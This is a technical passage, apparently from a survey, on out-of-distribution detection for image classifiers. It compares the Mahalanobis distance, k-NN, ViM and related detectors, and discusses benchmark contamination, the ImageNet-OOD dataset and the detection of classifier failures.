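The Mahalanobis distance is much weaker on near-OOD images. To find out why, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They split each image's squared distance into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space. OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variation, but about equally far in the remaining directions. Those remaining directions contributed so much to the total that they masked the difference.

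Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, d_0², which uses a single mean and covariance for the whole training set and ignores the classes:

relative distance = min_c d_c² − d_0².

Suppose an ID image has a squared distance of 100 in the useful directions and 540 in the others, while an OOD image has 140 and 500. Both total 640, so the plain distance cannot separate them. If the background distance is 120 in the useful directions for both images and equals the plain distance in the others, subtracting it gives a relative distance of −20 for the ID image and 20 for the OOD image.

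On the Wide ResNet, the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above MSP's 80.1%. The gain disappeared when Ren and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. There, the plain distance had an AUROC of 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative variation.

Subtracting the background distance can also hurt detection, because that distance is itself informative. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without any class information detected OOD images almost as well as the original. In *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), using the relative distance with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lowered FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 64.6%, but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 61.2%.

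Another approach corrects the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the matrix dynamically raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour detector (k-NN) compares an image with individual training images, so it needs no assumption about the shape of each class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed the following version:

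1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, ‖h‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Store the results.
2. Divide the new image's feature vector by its length too.
3. Compute its distance to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, with a minus sign, as the score.

This division, called normalisation, gives every vector length 1, so the vectors differ only in direction. The squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

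Normalisation can change which of two images is closer to a training image. Suppose a stored training image has features (10, 0), a new ID image has (20, 0), and an OOD image has (2.5, 4.3). The ID image's feature vector points in the same direction as the training image's but is 10 units away, while the OOD image's is about 8.6 units away. After normalisation, the ID image's distance is 0 and the OOD image's is about 1. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, normalisation lowered k-NN's average FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

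They used validation data to choose k, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With k at 1,000, an image scores as in-distribution only if about 1,000 training images lie nearby, which is close to the number in a whole ImageNet class (about 1,280). A few odd training images therefore have little influence on the score.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, k-NN had an AUROC of 97.4% on Textures but only 80.1% on SUN and 74.1% on Places. Its average over the four older ImageNet test sets was 84.4%, slightly below the energy score and far below ASH-S.

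The average rose to 90.9% on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. That result depends on retraining the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well k-NN works as a post-hoc detector.

### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a measure of distance to the energy score. It treats the training features as lying close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space, and measures how far a new image lies outside it:

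1. Shift the origin of the feature space to absorb the constants b.
2. Find the D perpendicular directions along which the training features extend most, using the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues, where each row of X holds one training image's shifted features. These directions span the main subspace.
3. For a new image, take the part of its shifted features that lies outside the main subspace. This is the residual, r.
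4. Multiply the length of r by a constant α to get an extra "virtual" logit. The constant is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual length.
5. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including the new one. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score:

ViM = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

This ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ minus the energy score, so an image looks OOD if its residual is long or its logits are low.

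In the three-feature example, the main subspace is the plane through the origin and the two class means. The OOD image at (5, 2, 0) is about 3.4 units from this plane. If α is 5, its virtual logit is 17, compared with ordinary logits of 5 and 2, and the virtual class has a probability above 99.99%. An image with the same ordinary logits but only 0.5 units from the plane has a virtual logit of 2.5, and its virtual class has a probability of 7%.

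Wang and colleagues tested the two components separately on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet:

| Score | AUROC on Textures | AUROC on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Residual length | 97.7% | 76.8% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% |

The residual worked well on textures but did worse than energy on the plants of iNaturalist. The average residual was 8.2 for the textures and 4.7 for the plants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM gains less on datasets with small residuals. They set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones, and found that a wide range of values worked about equally well.

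### Related detectors and what each one needs

Three later detectors also combine features with the classifier's weights or logits. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a nearest-neighbour score from a small sample of training images. NECO multiplies the maximum logit by the share of the feature vector's length that lies in a main subspace like ViM's. fDBD measures how far h lies from the boundaries at which the predicted class would change, divided by h's distance from the average training feature.

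The table shows what each detector has to store for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at four bytes per number.

| Detector | Needs training labels | Stored data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | yes | class means and covariance, 25 MB | none |
| Relative Mahalanobis | yes | also a global mean and covariance, 42 MB in all | none |
| k-NN | no | all training features, 10.5 GB | k, share of images to store |
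| ViM | no | subspace directions, about 9 MB | D |
| NNGuide | no | 1% of training features, 105 MB | k, share of images to store |
| NECO | no | subspace directions, at most 17 MB | size of the subspace |
| fDBD | no | one mean vector, 8 KB | none |

k-NN can use much less memory by storing only a sample of the training features. Sun and colleagues stored a random 1% of the ImageNet features, reduced k to 10, and got an average AUROC of 84.6%, no worse than with the full set. Getting access to the training data can be a bigger problem than memory.

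### The Mahalanobis reversal on ImageNet

In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 55.5%, a figure that Djurisic and colleagues copied. Its AUROC was 85.0% on Textures but only about 42% on SUN and Places, so it usually ranked scenes from those two datasets as more in-distribution than ImageNet photographs. Three years later, Müller and Hein compared 16 detection scores across 44 ImageNet networks and found that a normalised version of the Mahalanobis distance had the best average result.

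Part of the difference comes from how researchers computed the distance. Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 56% on BiT when they included features from lower layers, as in the original detector, and 86.6% when they used only the last features, without any normalisation.

Results also depend on the particular network. For a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.6% on iNaturalist and 70.5% on Textures. Wang and colleagues, also using a ViT-B/16, report 2.1% and 25.2%, although they removed four texture categories that overlap with ImageNet classes.

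Müller and Hein set out to explain this variation between networks. One of their examples is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. With this network, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, an OOD dataset that its creators checked for pictures of known classes. With a slightly less accurate ViT-B/16, the FPR95 was 31.3%.

### How the length of the feature vector breaks the Gaussian assumption

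If the feature vectors of a class follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, they should all have nearly the same length. SwinV2-B, for example, has 1,024 features. If each one varied independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared length would be 1,024, and nearly every vector would have a length between 30 and 34. More generally, the squared length should stay close to the sum of the features' variances plus the squared length of the class mean.

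Müller and Hein found that the lengths of feature vectors in SwinV2-B varied strongly both between and within classes, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The amount of variation also differed between classes, so a shared covariance matrix would be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

As a result, the distance largely reflected the length of the feature vector, so images with long vectors looked OOD and images with short ones looked ID, whichever group they belonged to. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the features of the NINCO images while leaving the ID images alone. Doubling the length of the NINCO features reduced FPR95 to zero. The detector accepted every OOD image as ID when the length was halved, and it also accepted a vector of all zeros.

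That last result follows from the way the distance uses the covariance. The squared distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly the number of features, here 1,024. A vector of zeros therefore passes if any class mean lies within a comparable distance of the origin.

Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The normalised vectors lie on a sphere, so they still cannot be exactly Gaussian, but they fit the assumption better. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the classes' variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

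The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected also came from more classes, 728 of the 1,000 instead of 634. If it had rejected 5% of the images at random, they would have come from about 920 classes, so it still rejected images from some classes more often than others.

These are FPR95s averaged over the five OpenOOD datasets for ImageNet. "21k" marks networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

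| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, 21k | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ViT-B/16, 21k, "augreg" recipe | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, 21k, "augreg2" recipe | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature vectors already had similar lengths. The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained weights but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations, which made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the FPR95 of the plain distance. On CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

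The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, the architecture on which the distance had failed badly in the early tests. Normalisation lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 43.0%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, take the reversal as a sign that the principle was sound and the features were at fault. That explanation fits SwinV2-B well, but for the early ResNet-50 results, the choice of layers and the training of the network are at least as likely to be the cause.

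Müller and Hein's explanation also accounts for some failures on trivial images. Black or single-colour pictures produce small activations and so have short feature vectors, which the plain Mahalanobis distance tends to classify as in-distribution. If failure means an FPR95 of at least 10%, the plain distance failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image with SwinV2-B, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none. However, with a DeiT3-B/16 transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k, the plain distance failed on 14 kinds and Mahalanobis++ on 15.

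Sun and colleagues say that ID images have longer feature vectors than OOD ones, and use this to explain why k-NN needs normalisation. But Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often had longer vectors than ImageNet photographs, and that shorter vectors came mainly from noise and other artificial images. Pearce and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar images produce smaller features therefore does not hold for all networks and datasets. Normalisation can help in either case because it gives every vector the same length.

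### Information that the features have lost

A distance-based detector can only use information that the backbone's features retain. Training rewards features that separate the known classes, so the network may discard other information, including properties that would make an OOD image easy to detect.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is especially serious when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Every training image is a slide, so recognising slides does not help a classifier tell one type of tissue from another.

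The theorem by Yang and colleagues assumes that the input consists of statistically independent class features and domain features, and that training finds a representation that keeps everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible. Storing domain features would then enlarge the representation without improving the predictions, so the best representation contains no information about them. They call this domain feature collapse.

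The paper acknowledges that real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly. The theorem also concerns information measured over the training images, so it does not strictly establish how the features respond to an image from a domain absent from training.

Their experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, food and playing cards. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset and used the rest as in-domain OOD data. The out-of-domain data included digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. These are average AUROCs for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ten of the datasets:

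| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| Energy | 78.0% | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4% | 94.4% |
| k-NN | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| k-NN on DINOv2 features, no fine-tuning | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Domain filter, then k-NN | 75.8% | 99.2% |

Digits and house numbers should be easy to tell from medical or satellite images, so 87% is a poor result for MSP. The Mahalanobis distance did much better with the same network, which suggests that the collapse was far from complete and that the features kept a good deal of information about the domain, which MSP did not use.

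DINOv2 is an image model trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. Its features made images from other domains easy to detect but were the worst at detecting new classes. The domain filter first rejects any image whose DINOv2 features are farther from the training images than a threshold that 99% of the training images meet. It then passes the rest to a detector that uses the fine-tuned network. The filter nearly solved the problem of detecting other domains but did not improve detection of new classes within the training domain.

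### New classes inside a known cluster

Images from a new class may also have features close to those of a known class's training images. In the three-feature example, an image with features (3.1, 0.1, 2) is closer to the mean of class A than most images of class A are. If it shows a pickup and class A is trucks, the Mahalanobis distance, k-NN and ViM will all accept it. They may score it higher than an unusual truck.

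*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of images that are likely to have this problem. It contains 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Because people had accepted each photograph as an example of a known class, many closely resemble one.

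Of 21 detectors tested on eight supervised networks, normalised versions of the Mahalanobis distance were best on six networks. The lowest FPR95 was still 64.4%, so even the best combination of network and detector accepted nearly two thirds of the OOD images. The results do not show how many of these images have the same features as a known class and how many differ in ways that the detectors do not measure.

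### Why papers classify ASH differently

Rozumnyi and colleagues sort detectors into four groups. Three of these are activation- and weight-based methods (ASH, ReAct, DICE and SCALE), feature-based methods (the Mahalanobis distance, k-NN, fDBD and NECO) and hybrids (ViM and NNGuide). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead discuss ASH, ReAct and ViM together as methods that modify the representation before scoring it. ReAct, like ASH, alters the features and then computes the energy score. Wang and colleagues list its source of information as features and logits in one table and as features alone in another.

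ASH can be called feature-based because it changes h, logit-based because its final score comes from the logits, or a hybrid for both reasons. It is not a feature-space detector in the way that the Mahalanobis distance and k-NN are, because it never compares h with the features of the training images.

ASH computes its threshold and scale factor from h before applying W, so it can respond to a change in the null space. In the three-feature example, if ASH-S keeps only the largest feature, it gives the typical class A image, (3, 0, 2), a score of 15.9 and the OOD image, (5, 2, 0), a score of 20.3, which is the wrong order. SCALE uses the same factors without pruning and gives 26.5 and 20.3, which is the right order. Neither score depends on where the training images lie, so neither method ensures that the OOD image gets the lower score.

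## Detecting new classes when the look of the images stays the same

Images in the usual OOD datasets for ImageNet differ from ImageNet images in source as well as class. Some come from a texture collection, for example, or a website for naturalists. The difference in source alone can make them much easier to detect. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted linear detectors to the features of ImageNet networks, using both ID and OOD images. The average AUROC was 98.9% when the detectors were fitted and tested on different images from the same OOD dataset, but 91.7% when they were tested on an OOD dataset not used in fitting.

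A clean test of new-class detection would change only the class. It would also ensure that the class is really new, which many OOD sets fail to do.

### Known classes in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. These are some of their results:

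| OOD set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1k has one for hay. The rest is accidental. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, and some photographs of table knives include a plate. Zebras and plates are both known classes.

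Contamination can make a better classifier look worse. One supposedly OOD photograph shows a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for MSP to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but was credited with a success because its confidence was low enough for MSP to reject the image.

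The figure for Places also casts doubt on some of the results in earlier sections. If 59.5% of its images show a known class, a detector that accepts 95% of those images has an FPR95 of at least 56.5%, however well it detects new classes. ReAct had an FPR95 of 33.9% on Places, so it flagged 66.1% of the images there, but only about 40.5% of the images in Places show no known class. ReAct must therefore have flagged at least two fifths of the images that do show one, and the benchmark counted those rejections as correct. The same threshold flags just 5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so perhaps the known objects in Places were small or the scenes looked unusual.

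Bitterwolf and colleagues found that removing the contaminated images lowered the FPR95 of both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on all four datasets they compared, so contamination had made its advantage look smaller than it was. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared the full and cleaned versions of all eleven sets, using a stronger network and the best of 21 detectors on each. Cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

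Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, whose 5,879 images in 64 classes they checked one by one. Some of its classes are very hard to detect. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. NINCO avoids contamination, but most of its images come from iNaturalist and other sources outside ImageNet, so they may still look different from the training images.

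### Choosing the images for ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues tried to solve both problems with ImageNet-OOD. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the ImageNet-1k classes, so that the known and new classes would share a collection process. They then narrowed down the classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and every category above or below them in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
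2. They removed everything that WordNet lists under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. It does not place cattle under "herbivore", although the herbivore images include cattle.
3. They compared the remaining classes with similar known classes by eye and kept 1,000 that they could tell apart. A viola, for instance, is too easy to mistake for a violin.
4. They removed classes that a broader reading of the known classes would include. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and then it is unclear whether a cat is new.
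5. They inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1k photographs in a ResNet-50's feature space, and removed confusing images and classes. "Aqualung" went at this stage, because nearly all its photographs show scuba divers, a known class.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors.

In the third step, comparing all 5,074 remaining classes with all 1,000 known ones would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore considered only classes that share a direct parent with a known class in WordNet. For "microwave", these include "oven" and "coffee maker". This reduced the number of comparisons to 13,831, but it also means that the new classes are all closely related to known ones.

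Some contamination may remain. The final check for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if the checkers looked at every one. Many of the new classes are dishes, such as sushi and casserole, which people usually photograph on plates.

### Nine detectors on two OOD sets

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, including ResNets, DenseNets and RegNets. They compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, a varied set that human labellers had checked for known classes. The table shows average AUROCs. In the failure-detection column, only correctly classified ImageNet images count as positive, while misclassified ones count as negative, along with images of new classes.

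| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
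| k-NN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Maximum cosine is the maximum logit with the lengths of the feature and weight vectors divided out.

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind MSP and ViM was level with it. The best detector there, maximum cosine, led MSP by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues tested ODIN and two other methods on a single ResNet-50. These followed the same pattern, and ODIN's lead over MSP shrank from 3.4 points to 1.2.

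Contamination can't explain much of this, since only about 5% of OpenImage-O shows known classes. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the look of the images. In the pictures where each detector's results differed most from MSP's, they found that ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures, while ASH-B tended to flag images that contain text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a dozen pictures from each dataset.

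The similarity between new and known classes may also explain the difference. Yang and colleagues chose the classes in ImageNet-OOD from the siblings of known classes, while OpenImage-O has no such restriction. Moving from OpenImage-O to ImageNet-OOD therefore probably makes the new classes more similar to the known ones, as well as making the images look more alike. The AUROCs in the table can't separate the two effects.

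ReAct did worse than MSP even on OpenImage-O, although it had clearly beaten MSP in its original ImageNet tests. Yang and colleagues took each detector's settings from the original papers, and ReAct's settings probably didn't suit all 13 networks.

### Known classes in a new style

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the class stays the same and the look changes. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 known classes. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of all 1,000, and ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. A new-class detector should accept all of these and reject ImageNet-OOD. These are the AUROCs for telling them apart:

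| Detector | ImageNet-C vs new classes | ImageNet-R vs new classes | ImageNet-Sketch vs new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ASH-B | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| k-NN | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Every detector usually scored a photograph of a new class higher than a sketch of a known class. MSP made this mistake least often, and k-NN made it almost three quarters of the time.

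Many restyled images are hard to classify, so a low score may be reasonable for some of them, but the detectors also reject many that the network classifies correctly. When Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 18% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 42% of the correctly classified ImageNet-R images. ViM rejected slightly more of these photographs (22%) but far more of these restyled images (69%).

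The restyled images might simply be further from the training data than the new classes are. To control for this, Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained without labels on a separate image collection. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph in this network's feature space, then split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected restyled images more easily than new classes at similar distances.

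They then fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each dataset. At zero distance, the fitted AUROC for energy was about 86% on ImageNet-R and 77% on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' confidence intervals overlapped for MSP but not for energy, ViM or ReAct. Zero distance would mean an exact copy of an ImageNet photograph, so these values are extrapolations. The result also depends on how well the separate network measures visual similarity.

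Yang and colleagues' simplest example is an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the bird, the network's confidence was still 98%, and MSP still ranked the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy ranked it above 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

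At 98% confidence, the energy score and the maximum logit differ by only 0.02. Energy's lower rank therefore means that the ostrich logit fell, while its margin over the other logits stayed large enough to keep MSP high. This single image shows only that such a drop can happen.

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Such a network has no known classes, so a detector should not be able to distinguish any dataset from ImageNet, and the AUROC should be about 50%. Instead, the detectors tended to flag blurry images as OOD and to treat noisy images and ImageNet-R as more in-distribution than ImageNet. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 50%.

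The check shows that the scores can respond to the look of an image without any learning. It doesn't explain the results on trained networks, which scored ImageNet-R as more OOD, not less. The 50% result for ImageNet-OOD is more useful because it supports the claim that those images look much like ImageNet's own.

Yang and colleagues conclude from all these tests that modern detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which grades subsets of ImageNet-21K by the size of both shifts, instead reports that semantic shift has the greater influence on most detectors. Their AUROC rose by nearly 40% between the smallest semantic shift and the largest.

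The two results may be compatible. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, detectors responded strongly to a large change in appearance, such as a sketch, and weakly to a small change in meaning, such as a sibling class. This leaves open how they would respond to a large change in meaning. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that "semantic shift" has no precise definition, so some benchmarks are trivial and others contain images that no detector could be expected to catch. They found that the choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of detector.

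### Why maximum logit did slightly better

Maximum logit scored 0.7 points higher than MSP on the new classes of ImageNet-OOD but 2.8 points lower on failure detection. Both tasks require low scores for the new classes, and they differ only in how they treat misclassified images of known classes.

The AUROC for new classes is a weighted average of two others. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

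AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID vs new) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID vs new).

Yang and colleagues report both parts, along with the AUROC for separating correct from misclassified ID images:

| Score | Correct ID vs new | Misclassified ID vs new | Correct vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

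Weighted by a ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.1%, the average is 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for maximum logit. Maximum logit's advantage comes entirely from the misclassified images, which add about 1.7 points, while the correctly classified images subtract about 0.5. Yang and colleagues also compared the rankings directly and found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically.

The husky example suggests why. A photograph that fits several similar classes gets a low MSP but a high maximum logit, and the classifier may well choose the wrong class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that scores based on the logits perform very poorly on ambiguous images. When the ID test set contained only ImageNet photographs with more than one valid label, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

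This gain is legitimate for new-class detection, because the misclassified images still belong to known classes. But it is not evidence that maximum logit recognises new classes better than MSP does, and maximum logit is worse for a user who wants to catch errors.

### How far the result extends

The low scores of Mahalanobis and k-NN are weak evidence of how well the best feature-space detectors perform. Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, and they did not normalise the features for the Mahalanobis distance, a step that usually helped in Müller and Hein's tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested transformers. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM all clearly beat MSP on NINCO. The plain Mahalanobis distance often did worse on other networks, while the relative version improved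 on MSP fairly consistently.

ImageNet-OOD also lacks animals, although many ImageNet-1k classes are animals. It therefore almost completely excludes the problem of telling a new species from a known one, which is among the hardest tasks in NINCO. Its class list still includes a few kinds of people and plants, such as astronauts, nurses and prickly pears, because some concepts appear in WordNet in more than one place or under unexpected headings.

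The features contain more information about the new classes than current detectors use. In experiments with two ResNets and two vision transformers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used OOD images to find the feature directions that best separated them from ID images. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so someone without examples of the OOD data would not know which directions to keep.

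The same paper trained a linear classifier on both ID and ImageNet-OOD features to estimate how much information the features lack. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95%. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, but a non-linear detector might reduce it. Lee and Kang's experiment also shows that a classifier trained this way may partly learn to recognise the dataset.

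By 2026, results on ImageNet-OOD were much better. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that NECO, the best of 21 detectors on that dataset, reached an AUROC of 96.2% and an FPR95 of 18.8% with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The best AUROC with a ResNet-50 was 85.6%. They give no MSP result for EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from NECO and how much from the network.

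EVA02-L may already have learned to recognise many of the "new" classes by name. Before its final training on ImageNet-1k, it was trained with the labels of ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the images for ImageNet-OOD. Two large networks pretrained without labels, DINOv2-g and DINOv3-7B, reached 91.5% and 90.0%. These scores are lower than EVA02-L's but well above the ResNet-50's, so prior exposure to the labels can't account for all of the progress. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, on NINCO, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped about as much with classes outside that collection as with classes inside it.

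Images from the same source as ImageNet don't necessarily look the same as ImageNet's either. Rozumnyi and colleagues suspect that ImageNet-OOD keeps some covariate shift. On their own dataset of mislabelled ImageNet photographs, Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 65.0%. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead builds ImageNet-X by dividing ImageNet's own classes into known and new ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides. The drawback is that an ordinary ImageNet classifier has already learned all of them.

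### Whether detectors should flag new classes or errors

MSP detected failures best in every comparison Yang and colleagues made, including those with restyled images. This agrees with Jaeger and colleagues, who argued a year earlier that detectors should be judged by how well they identify the classifier's actual errors, rather than images that count as outliers.

They give the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it sees a species of ape that was missing from its training images, people can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they agree that "ape" is the right answer. If the classifier gives that answer, rejecting the picture achieves nothing.

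They propose measuring the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets three of five images right, and the order from highest to lowest score is right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Accepting one image, then two, and so on gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and reduce this to 0.13. A classifier with only one error, ranked last, would get 0.04. AURC therefore falls when the classifier makes fewer errors, as well as when the scores detect errors better.

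Jaeger and colleagues used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to compare confidence scores on six image datasets, testing them on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. MSP, or a version averaged over several randomised runs of the network, was best or close to best on almost everything except new classes. On CIFAR-100 test images, a vision transformer had a lower (better) AURC with MSP (0.014) than with the Mahalanobis distance (0.021). OOD detectors did best when the new classes came from a very different dataset.

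They write that this advantage disappears when the new classes resemble the known ones. In their results, however, the Mahalanobis distance still did slightly better than MSP when the CIFAR-100 transformer received CIFAR-10 images, with an AURC of 0.219 against 0.238.

They also found that comparisons can underrate MSP when probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1 and tie. For a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

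*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts the task that Jaeger and colleagues defined and also reports that OOD detectors are poorly suited to it. That settles the question for people who want to detect failures, but not for those who build the continually learning systems that Yang and colleagues envision.

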